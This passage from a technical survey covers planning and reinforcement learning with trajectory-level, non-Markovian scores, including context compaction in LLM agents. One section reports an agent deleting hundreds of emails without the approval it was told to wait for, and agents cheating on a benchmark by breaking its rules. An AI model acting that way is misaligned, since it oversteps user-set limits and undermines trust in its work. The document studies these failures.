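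A deterministic policy can leave out most of these histories because it would never produce them. The states so far determine its past actions, so only the states can vary. In the smaller example this leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories at the last step, and the number still doubles with every further step. If the start is fixed and transitions are deterministic, only one history per step remains, and ten entries are enough.

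Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, learn from ratings of whole episodes. They acknowledge that the optimal policy may need memory, but in practice they search only among Markov policies because policies with memory often become intractable over long horizons. Their theoretical guarantee, which compares the learner with the best policy of any kind, assumes a search over all policies, so it doesn't cover the restricted search. On the task with L and R, a learner limited to Markov policies would lose half the attainable value in every episode, however many ratings it received.

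A good policy seldom needs the full history. In the gambling example, the running total is enough. Rohwedder and Zenklusen (2026) prove in *Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes* that, for scores with diminishing returns, a policy can come within a factor of order log H of the optimum while basing each decision on only about log H points from its past.

### Language models and their context

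A language model that writes a single answer needs no memory beyond its state. In the usual formulation, which *SeeUPO* (2026) sets out, the state is the query plus all the tokens (words or parts of words) written so far, an action is the next token, and a deterministic transition appends that token to the state. A Markov policy can then be optimal however the judge scores the finished answer, as with the coding agent whose state is its whole interaction.

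When the model uses tools, their outputs, such as web pages and test results, introduce randomness. The policy can still see the full history as long as the context (the text the model receives as input) keeps every message and result. But long tasks can exceed the context window, the maximum length of this input. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one set of software tasks.

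Developers therefore shorten the history. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, uses a context-construction rule to turn the interaction so far into the next input. The rule may append, summarise or reorganise the material. If it turns two different histories into the same input, the model has the same problem as at the junction, because it can't distinguish histories that may call for different actions.

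The simplest rule is to keep only the most recent steps. If twelve idle steps separate the start from the junction, a policy that remembers only the last ten steps scores 0.5, no more than a Markov policy. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) describes the same limit for agents that try to visit all states evenly. The best sliding-window policy has better guarantees than the best Markov policy but generally falls short of one with full memory.

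### What summaries leave out

Most agents instead replace a long history with a summary, a step called compaction. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that the agent has to write this summary before knowing the next question, which makes compaction equivalent to one-way communication, in which one party sends a single message and another must answer a question from it. They prove that the shortest summary that achieves a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does. At the junction with k branches, for example, a summary of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ forms, so the policy scores at most 2ᵇ/k.

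Summaries used in practice can be far from this optimum. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, made far fewer errors at the same size. Few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary items, though, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary work.

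In ordinary work, the harm from losing information depends on whether it exists anywhere else. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, made agents compact their context at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens during long programming and research tasks. The threshold had no measurable effect on scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. The agents could reread the files they had written. Files are part of the environment's state, so they serve as memory, as a chalk mark at the junction would for the agent that started in L or R. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) finds that search agents lack this backup, because most of the evidence they collect exists only in the context.

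Rules also exist only in the context. In one benchmark that Salle and colleagues used, agents had to rebuild a program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original. These three rules appeared once, in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule stays missing from later summaries. The loss ranged from 0.51 rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex, and may shrink further as models improve. This loss doesn't explain why agents started to cheat, because in these runs cheating began before the first summary.

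In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before acting. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue explains that this had worked on a toy inbox. But her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). A test on short episodes could not have revealed the problem, because the full history would still have fitted into the context.

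*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this failure with a different model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number fell from 30 to 13. Something else must explain the remaining violations, perhaps the way summaries described the task. One summary had changed it to deleting promotional and spam emails.

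Estimates of how many instructions survive summarization differ widely. In the main tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summaries kept 17% of the constraints inserted into long conversations. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next summary. Part of the gap arises because Salle and colleagues also counted descriptions of what to build, 94% of which survived, while only about 64% of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also relied mostly on small open-weight models and often joined unrelated conversations to reach the required length, so their figure is probably too low for current coding agents. When they had a separate program extract the constraints and attach them to each summary, more than 90% survived.

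### Hidden tool state

An agent with a complete transcript may still lack part of the state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) and *Agent Lightning* (2025) therefore model agents as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the policy observes only part of the state. If a command toggles a server's maintenance mode and prints nothing, for example, the right next action depends on how many times the agent has run it, which the latest output doesn't show.

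In such cases memory can be necessary even if the score is additive and the aim is to maximise its expected value, because past observations help to identify the present state. If only the agent uses the command, it can tell from the transcript whether maintenance mode is on. If other people use it too, even a perfect record of the agent's own actions is not enough, and the agent has to query the server before it acts. Memory can also help when the state is fully visible but several agents interact. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent with memory can then return an earlier favour.

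## Computing the best policy and when this is intractable

Even with the transition probabilities and a way to compute any trajectory's score, a planner still has to find a policy with the highest expected score. The time this takes depends partly on whether the score is given as a complete table or as a short formula.

### Scores in a table

With a table that lists u(τ) for every trajectory, backward induction works on histories instead of states. The value of a history that ends in a state at step H is the highest score of any trajectory that completes it. For a shorter history g that ends in state s at step h, compute

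V(g) = max over a of Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) · V(g, a, s′).

On the example with L and R, the procedure compares L-a with L-b and R-a with R-b, and finds the policy with memory that always scores 1. The running time is proportional to the number of trajectories, which can reach (|S| · |A|)^H. The procedure is fast relative to the size of its input, because the table is just as long.

Such a table is too large to write down for a long task. For the earlier 20-step process, it could have 10³² entries. Linear programming doesn't help either. A policy's value is linear in the trajectory probabilities d(τ), as Drago and colleagues note, but the linear program would need one variable for every trajectory.

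Practical scores are succinct, meaning that a formula, program or trained network computes u(τ) quickly from τ. The input to the planning problem is then short, so a running time exponential in H can be exponential in the input length. Drago and colleagues describe planning with general trajectory scores as intractable, and a reduction from a logic problem shows why.

### A logical formula as the score

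In the 3-SAT problem, each variable is true or false. A clause joins three variables or their negations by "or" (∨), and a formula joins clauses by "and" (∧). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and itself belongs to NP. Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a planning problem:

1. For a formula with n variables, create a process with one state, two actions (true and false) and n steps.
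2. Let the action at step h set the variable xₕ. Every trajectory is then an assignment, and every assignment is a trajectory.
3. Let u(τ) be 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. This score is as short as the formula.
4. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the policy that plays it has a value of 1. Otherwise every policy has a value of 0.
5. A fast planner would therefore decide 3-SAT: compute an optimal deterministic policy, run it once and look at the score.

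Planning with succinct scores is therefore NP-hard. Take this formula with three variables, where ¬ means "not":

(¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

Each clause excludes one of the eight assignments. In order, the clauses exclude TFF, TFT, FFF and FTT, where TFF means that x₁ is true and the other two variables are false. The remaining assignments, TTT, TTF, FTF and FFT, score 1. The score fails the tail-swap test because the tail TT scores 1 and FT scores 0 after T, but these scores are reversed after F. The planner therefore can't rate the later actions independently of the first. Trying all eight assignments is easy, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments.

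In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) build a similar process from the same logic problem, but their state records all the values chosen so far. This makes the score additive, as it is for the coding agent whose state is its whole interaction. Backward induction then applies, but the process has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 states for n variables, which is 15 for three variables.

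A per-step reward for each action in a satisfying assignment does lead to the right policy here, but writing down this reward requires knowing the assignment. Prajapat and colleagues similarly note that, for scores with diminishing returns, a suitable Markov reward exists for the best Markov policy, but finding it is as hard as the original problem.

Assuming P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. Karimi and Tan also use a stronger conjecture, the randomised exponential time hypothesis. It states that, for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm reliably solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). Since the planning problem above has one step per variable, the conjecture implies that solving it takes time exponential in the horizon.

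### Approximate solutions

With this score, finding an approximately optimal policy is as hard as finding the best one. A deterministic policy scores either 0 or 1, so an algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the best score would decide 3-SAT.

Scoring well is easier when the score gives partial credit. Let u(τ) be the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies, and suppose every clause contains three different variables. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step, a clause fails with probability 1/8, because all three of its literals must be false. The expected score is therefore 7/8 for every such formula.

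A deterministic policy can do at least as well. At each step, it picks the action that would give the higher expected score if coin flips decided all later steps. This expected score never falls. In the example, both values of x₁ leave it at 7/8. If the planner sets x₁ to true, setting x₂ to true as well satisfies all four clauses.

Setting each variable by a coin flip achieves at least 7/8 (87.5%) of the best score on average. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share above 7/8, such as 88%, even for formulas with a satisfying assignment.

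### Scores that only a judge can evaluate

When the score is written as a formula, a planner can inspect its clauses, but when only a judge can evaluate trajectories, the planner has to submit them and learn from the judge's answers. This black-box setting has a lower bound that doesn't depend on any conjecture about P and NP.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, and one sequence of H actions, chosen at random, scores 1 while all others score 0. Until a query tries the right sequence, each answer rules out only one sequence. After q queries and a final guess, the chance of having found the right one is at most (q + 1)/2ᴴ. For H = 20, a 50% chance of finding it therefore takes about 524,000 queries, and each additional step doubles that number.

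Each comparison covers two trajectories, so about 262,000 comparisons could be enough if the judge never makes a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues collected 139 comparisons a day, and at that rate this would take more than five years. The search is easier if judges give credit for partial progress. A learned network whose weights are available is not a black box in this sense, but planning with it can still be NP-hard.

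### When chance sets some of the variables

*Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985) introduced stochastic satisfiability, in which chance sets some of the variables. In the version used here, the agent sets x₁, a fair coin sets x₂, the agent sets x₃, and so on. In the corresponding decision process, each coin toss determines the next state, which shows the result. The score is again 1 if the complete assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

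In the three-variable example, setting x₁ to true now has a value of only 1/2, because if the coin sets x₂ to false, one of the first two clauses fails whatever the agent does next. Setting x₁ to false has a value of 1, because the agent can then always set x₃ to the opposite of x₂. When the agent controlled all three variables, both choices for x₁ could lead to a score of 1.

Deciding whether some policy satisfies the formula with probability above one half is PSPACE-complete, which means it is PSPACE-hard and can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Closely approximating the highest probability a policy can achieve is also PSPACE-hard.

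For an ordinary 3-SAT formula, a satisfying assignment is a short proof that the answer is yes. When coins set some of the variables, the policy may need a different action for every sequence of coin results. A formula with 100 variables, half of them set by coins, can have 2⁵⁰ such sequences, about 10¹⁵. Backward induction can still explore the histories one branch at a time, keeping only a partial result for each step, so it needs little computer memory but takes exponential time.

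The agent's policy may also need memory. For example, the formula may require x₅ to equal x₂, but the state in which the agent chooses x₅ shows only the coin result for x₄.

### Memory and hardness

Memory and computing time are separate costs, and all four combinations occur:

| Family of problems | Does the best policy need memory? | Computing the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive scores, listed states | No | Polynomial time |
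| One junction with k starts and k actions | Yes | Polynomial time |
| 3-SAT formula, agent sets all variables | No | NP-hard |
| 3-SAT formula, coins set every other variable | In general, yes | PSPACE-hard |

The best policy for the junction is easy to find because there are only k² trajectories to compare. But even a small policy can be hard to find, as in the 3-SAT problem, where the best policy is a list of n actions.

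Memory can even make planning easier. Suppose the environment picks a random clause of a formula and shows it to the agent in the first state. The agent then passes through n identical junctions and sets one variable at each. The score is 1 if the agent's assignment makes that clause true.

A policy with memory only has to satisfy the one clause it has seen, so its value is always 1. A Markov policy must use the same assignment whichever clause was drawn at random, so its value is the fraction of clauses that assignment satisfies. Finding the best Markov policy therefore means maximising the number of satisfied clauses, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum unless P = NP. If the formula consists of all eight possible clauses on three variables, every Markov policy has a value of exactly 7/8.

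Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, found the same reversal in a problem about payments. A principal pays an agent but sees only the states that result from the agent's actions, not the actions themselves. Both plan ahead. For some constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a Markov payment policy worth at least 1 − δ times as much as the best Markov policy, but finding a near-optimal policy with memory takes polynomial time.

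Memory helps the principal because it can threaten to give the agent less utility later if the agent leaves the intended path. The policy only needs to store one number, the utility promised to the agent for the remaining steps, rather than the whole path. The algorithm rounds these promises to a grid and runs backward induction over pairs of states and promises. The resulting policy is worth at least as much to the principal as the optimal one, but the agent may gain up to ε by ignoring a recommendation.

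To remove this incentive, the algorithm replaces a share √ε of each payment with the same share of the principal's reward and then updates its recommendations. The principal loses at most (H + 1)√ε as a result. With H = 20 steps and ε equal to one millionth, that is at most 0.021, on a scale where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. This problem has additive rewards and no trajectory preferences, but in both settings, restricting policies to Markov ones can create a hard problem.

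Banning randomised policies can also make planning intractable. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, consider two-step processes in which any one final reward may turn out lower than expected, and the planner wants the best worst-case result. Finding the best randomised policy takes polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. This work doesn't concern preferences either.

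### Easy to learn, hard to optimise

A few comparisons can be enough to learn a score that is intractable to optimise. Suppose the score is u(τ) = w · f(τ), where f(τ) is the number of clauses that τ satisfies. The learner knows the formula and can compute f, but doesn't know whether the judge likes satisfied clauses (w = 1) or dislikes them (w = −1).

When the judge compares two trajectories, one of which satisfies one more clause than the other, the Bradley–Terry probability of picking the one with more satisfied clauses is 0.73 if w = 1 and 0.27 if w = −1. The majority of eleven such comparisons gives the correct value of w about 95% of the time, however long the formula is. If that value is w = 1, the learner knows the score completely, but finding the best policy requires solving the NP-hard problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

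More structure may not make planning tractable. Karimi and Tan construct a process in which known features describe the values of policies as well as the score. For every policy in a given class, the expected reward after any state and action is a linear function of these features, whose number grows roughly as n³. Even if the learner can query a simulator at any state and action, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the class is NP-hard. Their setting has numerical rewards and no preferences, but it shows that finding a near-best policy can be hard even with a compact linear description.

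### Visiting states evenly

Several theorems cover scores that are more natural than logical formulas. The three discussed here come from work that does not involve judges or comparisons, but they apply to preferences if a judge's hidden score has the same form, because a planner that knows this score faces the same problem.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* considers an agent that should visit states evenly within one episode. The agent's score is the entropy −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of steps spent in state s. This score is highest when all shares are equal. If visits only have to be even on average over many episodes, a randomised Markov policy is always sufficient. For a single episode, the best policy may need memory, and the paper proves that finding it is NP-hard.

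The proof has a doubtful step, which turns an optimal policy with memory into an optimal Markov policy by averaging the action probabilities over all histories that end in the same state. The resulting policy is not always optimal. In the example with L and R, suppose 99% of episodes start in L. The best policy with memory plays a after L and b after R, so the averaged policy plays a 99% of the time. The averaged policy has a value of 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.980, but always playing a has a value of 0.99.

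The theorem's conclusion is still correct, because a simpler reduction proves it. In this reduction, an agent moves along the edges of a graph with N vertices from a fixed start, and the episode ends after N visits, counting the start. The entropy reaches its maximum, log N, exactly when the agent visits every vertex once. Such a route is a Hamiltonian path, and deciding whether one exists from a given start is NP-complete. Since all moves are deterministic, the best policy needs no memory, so the need for memory cannot be what makes the problem hard.

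### Scores with diminishing returns

A score is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if a visit adds no more to the score of a set of visits than to the score of any subset. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects items from several groups and earns nothing for items beyond a group's quota. They prove that, even with deterministic transitions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of order (log OPT)^(1−γ) of the optimum OPT, for any γ > 0. The result assumes that some problem in NP has no randomised algorithm whose running time is only slightly more than polynomial.

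The proof goes back to the group Steiner tree problem. Given a graph and k groups of vertices, the task is to find the shortest tree that contains a given root and at least one vertex from each group. In outline, a good planner would solve this problem too well:

1. Turn vertices into states and edges into actions, splitting long edges into several steps. Let the score count the groups visited.
2. Set the horizon to twice the length of the shortest tree, which is long enough to walk all the way round it. If the planner always achieves at least 1/α of the best score, its first walk visits at least k/α groups.
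3. Remove these groups and plan again from the root. Each round leaves at most a share 1 − 1/α of the remaining groups, so about α · ln k rounds cover them all.
4. Together, the walks contain a tree at most about 2α · ln k times as long as the shortest one.

Eran Halperin and Robert Krauthgamer proved in 2003 that, under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm comes within a factor of order (log k)^(2−γ) of the shortest tree. The number of rounds contributes one factor of log k, so α must contribute the remaining factor of about (log k)^(1−γ). Prajapat and colleagues state their theorem for Markov policies to show that the difficulty doesn't come from storing histories.

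### Reaching a target total

Planning can also be hard with an additive score if the aim is to reach a target. Xu and Mannor (2011) prove in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* that maximising the probability of reaching a given total is NP-hard. The problem is also NP-hard when this probability is a constraint instead of the objective.

The knapsack problem shows how the difficulty can arise. Each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pack the most valuable set whose total weight is at most W. In the planning version, an agent decides at step i whether to take item i. If it does, it loses wᵢ points and, with a small probability proportional to the item's value, wins M points and makes no more choices. M is larger than W, and the target is M − W points.

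The agent then reaches the target only if the prize arrives while the items taken weigh no more than W. If the probabilities are small enough, the chance of success is almost exactly proportional to the total value of the items taken within this limit. The best policy therefore solves the knapsack problem. It needs no memory, because the agent's fixed plan determines the running total at every step before the prize.

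This kind of hardness is milder than 3-SAT's. Xu and Mannor give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, whose running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers but not in how many digits they have. If rewards are whole numbers from −10 to 10, a 20-step episode has at most 401 possible totals, and backward induction over states and totals is quick. If rewards have 30 digits, there can be too many totals for this to be practical.

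If a judge always picks the run with the higher total reward, an agent's win rate against a rival that always scores T is its probability of scoring more than T. With small whole-number rewards, a designer can compute the policy with the highest win rate against such a rival. The hardness theorem is a concern mainly when scores have many significant digits.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Since NP-hardness concerns the worst case, small instances can still be easy. With two actions, one state and 20 steps, a computer can try all 1,048,576 action sequences. Prajapat and colleagues stress that their theorem is a worst-case result, and their training method worked well in simulated and real applications.

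The difficulty of random 3-SAT formulas depends heavily on the number of clauses per variable. When there are few, almost all formulas have a satisfying assignment, and most algorithms find one easily. When there are many, almost no formulas have one, and it is often relatively easy to prove that a given formula doesn't. The hardest formulas are in between, at around 4.2 clauses per variable, where about half have a satisfying assignment.

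Extra structure in the score can also make a hardness result inapplicable. The theorem on diminishing returns covers scores for which earlier visits can make a later one worthless. If earlier visits can remove at most a share c of a later visit's worth, known single-agent algorithms guarantee a share 1 − c of the best score (70% for c = 0.3), according to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*.

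But some tasks seem hard in almost every instance. Suppose a software agent scores 1 for recovering a long random password from its cryptographic hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but difficult to reverse. Checking an answer takes a fraction of a second. If the hash function is secure, no efficient planner succeeds on more than a tiny share of passwords.

Good results on typical tasks also don't show how much better a policy could be. If a trained policy satisfies 97% of a formula's clauses, anyone can confirm this by counting, and presenting a better policy would prove that one exists. But when 97% is the maximum, no known method always produces a short proof of that. When training stops improving the score, the policy may be optimal, or the algorithm may have failed to find a better one.

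## Restructuring the problem so that planning is feasible

When a score does not split into steps, adding a short summary of the past to the state often makes backward induction possible again. If no short summary exists, other methods can find a good policy, though with weaker guarantees.

### Adding a summary to the state

Suppose a robot on a grid of 100 cells scores 1 if it collects a key and then opens a door within 20 steps, and 0 otherwise. The state is the robot's cell. In a cell between the key and the door, the best move depends on whether the robot already has the key. The step number isn't enough to determine this, because the robot's wheels sometimes slip. There are 4¹⁹ possible sequences of moves (about 2.7 × 10¹¹) before the last step, but the planner only needs to track whether the robot has no key, has the key or has opened the door.

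A reward machine is a finite automaton that keeps this kind of record as it reads the trajectory step by step. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set U of machine states with two rules. One rule, δ, determines the next machine state from the current one and the latest events, and the other assigns a reward to each transition. A separate labelling function L provides the events, such as "key" or "door".

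In the example, the machine starts in the state "no key". It moves to "key" when the robot enters the key's cell. From "key", it moves to "open" and gives a reward of 1 when the robot enters the door's cell. Entering the door's cell without the key changes nothing.

The planner now plans over pairs (s, u) of a cell and a machine state. If the robot moves to s′, the machine state becomes δ(u, L(s′)), so the transitions between pairs are still Markov. The rewards add up to the score, and backward induction finds the best policy. The only memory this policy needs is u.

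Only 199 of the 100 × 3 = 300 pairs matter, because the robot is never in the key's cell without the key, or in the door's cell with the key and the door still closed, and a single state is enough once the door is open. The running time is H · |S|² · |A| · |U|, or 2.4 million operations for all 300 pairs.

The idea is older than reward machines. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton et al., 2006) builds on 1996 work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, who described rewards for past behaviour in temporal logic and translated them into a larger Markov process. If only the first visit to a goal earns a reward, for instance, the state needs one extra bit to record whether the goal has been visited. Every sequence of original states corresponds to exactly one sequence of enlarged states, with the same probabilities and rewards, so an optimal policy for the larger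 process is optimal for the original one.

Finding the smallest enlarged process can require a lot of preprocessing, while a quick translation may create many unnecessary states. As a compromise, Thiébaux and colleagues create enlarged states only when a search reaches them.

The tail-swap test shows how small the summary can be. Two beginnings that reach the same state at the same step can share a summary if replacing one with the other changes the score by the same amount whatever tail follows. The best action is then the same after both. If each group of such beginnings has its own summary, the score passes the test on the enlarged states and is additive there. In the example with L and R, the two beginnings belong to different groups, so the summary needs one bit.

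This method fails when there are too many groups. A task with m stages in a fixed order needs m + 1 machine states, but collecting m items in any order needs 2ᵐ, because the machine has to record which items are missing. With 20 items on the 100-cell grid, there are about 105 million pairs of cell and machine state.

### Learning the machine from data

Writing a reward machine by hand requires knowing which events matter and in what order. Programs can infer the machine from trajectories instead, but according to *FORM* (2025), this quickly becomes infeasible as the number of machine states or observable events grows. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that when the environment is only partly visible, the smallest machine that fits the data is not always the best one to act on.

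Errors in detecting events also lead to wrong machines. If a camera mistakes another object for the key, the robot may head for the door too early. Parac and colleagues' method therefore keeps a probability for each machine state, gives less weight to uncertain observations, and learns a new machine when a trajectory doesn't seem to fit the current one. In tests with noisy event detectors, it performed about as well as methods with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember.

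*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to infer a reward machine from an expert's behavior without the event labels that the earlier *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) required. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A logic solver then searches for labels and a machine that fit all such pairs.

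Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| · k² are enough to identify the machine if it has at most k states. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, with a four-state machine, this length is 256. In the experiment, histories of length 9 were enough, but they produced 414 million pairs. Choosing only informative pairs reduced this to 292,000 and cut the running time from about two hours to one. The method assumes access to an expert's optimal policy, which someone still looking for a good policy usually doesn't have.

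*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a known automaton, rather than a human judge, to generate preferences. The automaton ranks trajectories, mainly by how many subgoals they complete in the right order, and the agent learns a reward from these rankings.

None of these methods infers a machine from a judge's comparisons, but the tail-swap test might make this possible. If a judge prefers tail q to q′ after one beginning and q′ to q after another, the two beginnings must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues give their solver the same kind of constraint. A judge who makes mistakes would have to repeat each comparison. If the designer can supply the machine, they only need to fit a per-step reward for each pair (s, u), as for any additive score.

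### Tracking a running total

For some scores the summary is a number, such as the total so far in the gambling example. More generally, let the score be g(c), where g is a known function and c is the sum of known terms wₕ(s, a). The planner adds the running total to the state. It sets V_{H+1}(s, c) = g(c) and computes, for earlier steps,

Vₕ(s, c) = max over a of Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′, c + wₕ(s, a)).

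If M different totals can occur, this takes H · |S|² · |A| · M operations. Like Xu and Mannor's pseudo-polynomial algorithm, it is fast only if M is small.

The planner can limit M by rounding every wₕ(s, a) to the nearest multiple of δ. Each total is then off by at most Hδ/2. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so each trajectory's score is off by at most Hδ/8. The best policy for the rounded terms therefore loses at most twice that, Hδ/4.

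With 20 steps, totals between −10 and 10 and an acceptable loss of 0.01, δ can be 0.002. This gives about 10,000 rounded totals, and a process with 10 states and 4 actions needs about 80 million operations. The argument depends on g having a gentle slope, because if g jumps from 0 to 1 at a target, a tiny rounding error can turn a success into a failure.

### Learning the total from success and failure

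When the terms wₕ(s, a) are unknown, an agent can learn them while it acts. Chatterji and colleagues write the hidden score behind each success-or-failure label as w · φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a known list of d features of the trajectory and w is an unknown list of weights. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit w to all labels so far by logistic regression.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from past episodes.
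3. Give each trajectory an optimistic score, which is its predicted chance of success plus one bonus for unfamiliar features and another for rarely tried actions.
4. Find the policy with the highest expected optimistic score, run it for one episode and record the label.

Regret is the total value lost over N episodes compared with always using the best policy, which may have memory. For this algorithm, regret grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem allows arbitrary features of the whole trajectory, so it covers scores that can't be split into separate scores for each step. But it doesn't bound the computing time for step 4 of the algorithm, which can be as hard as 3-SAT.

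A second version runs in polynomial time under two assumptions. The features must be sum-decomposable, φ(τ) = Σ φₕ(sₕ, aₕ), so that the planner can track running totals. They must also be explorable, meaning that features from different steps are orthogonal and that, in every direction of feature space, some policy's average features reach at least a fixed distance ω. Explorability limits the bonus for unfamiliar features, which this version adds up step by step.

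To collect enough data, the algorithm uses a separate exploration policy with probability 1/t^(1/3) in episode t. This raises the regret to order N^(2/3), so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes instead of four. The bound is also very loose. With ten features, even ignoring constants, its leading term exceeds N, the largest possible regret, until there are more than 10¹² episodes.

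The explorability assumption rules out the most obvious features, such as Chatterji and colleagues' first example, which has one feature for each combination of step, state and action. With these features, some changes to the weights leave every trajectory's total the same. This is the redundancy that makes BᵀB non-invertible in Drago and colleagues' method. No policy can make progress in the direction of such a change, so a designer has to choose features that avoid the redundancy.

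The planner for the second version tracks three totals, one for the predicted score and one for each bonus. If the totals are at most ζ in size and the acceptable planning loss is ε, the planner's table for each step has |S| · (12H²ζ/ε)³ entries. This size is polynomial, but for H = 20, ζ = 10 and ε = 0.01 the table has about 10²⁰ entries per state.

Most of these entries are unnecessary. The bonus for rarely tried actions is added at the end, so it can serve as an ordinary per-step reward. The algorithm caps the sum of the predicted chance and the other bonus at 1, so it needs to track that bonus only until the bonus reaches 1. With these two changes and the rounding argument above, about 1.3 × 10⁸ entries per state are enough for the same ε.

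Chatterji and colleagues don't test either version. In their experiment, they use a policy-gradient method to train a memoryless policy on a grid where the agent succeeds by staying near a goal for the last three steps.

### Planning from the current history

The methods so far compute an action for every situation that could arise, but during an episode an agent needs only the next action for its actual history. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses this fact to plan for scores that depend on how often each state and action occurs in a single run, such as the entropy score for visiting states evenly.

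For such scores, the current state and a list of visit counts are enough to summarize the history. In the process with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this reduces the 2.7 × 10³¹ histories at the last step to about 10¹⁶ combinations, which is still too many for a table. Santos and colleagues give later visits less weight, so their weighted counts also record the order of visits and no longer reduce the number of cases.

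Their planner uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each action, it builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating these steps:

1. Follow the tree from the current history, favouring actions that have scored well or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add the first new situation to the tree.
3. Complete the episode with random or rule-of-thumb actions and compute the score of the whole trajectory.
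4. Update the average score of each action along the path.

The agent then takes the action that looks best, observes the result and searches again. With 4,000 repetitions before each action, the planner beat both baselines on eight of nine tasks and tied with the better one on the ninth. When it had to imitate another policy in a task with a car on a hill, its average error was 0.04, compared with 0.07 for the better baseline and 0.18 for random actions. But neither baseline has memory, so the results don't show how close the planner comes to the best policy.

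The search is guaranteed to find the best action with unlimited repetitions, but not with a fixed number. In the 20-step task where only one sequence of actions scores, 4,000 simulated runs have at most a 0.4% chance of finding that sequence before the planner takes its first action. The planner also needs a simulator and a score that it can compute automatically. At 4,000 runs per action, it scores 800,000 simulated trajectories in a 200-step episode, far more than a human judge could compare.

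### Training the memory with the policy

Another option is to learn what to remember. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a fixed number of memory states. One network chooses the next memory state from the previous one, the last action and the new observation, and another chooses the action from the memory state alone. A reward machine has a similar structure, but its rules are fixed rather than learned.

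Since choosing a memory state works like choosing an action, the usual policy-gradient method applies. Let mₕ be the memory state, oₕ the observation and θ the parameters of both networks. For a trajectory score, the gradient of the value is

∇J(θ) = E[ u(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(mₕ, aₕ | mₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁, oₕ) ].

The transition probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. Each run gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and updating θ in that direction makes the memory updates and actions of high-scoring runs more likely. The formula holds for any trajectory score, whether or not it is a sum of per-step rewards.

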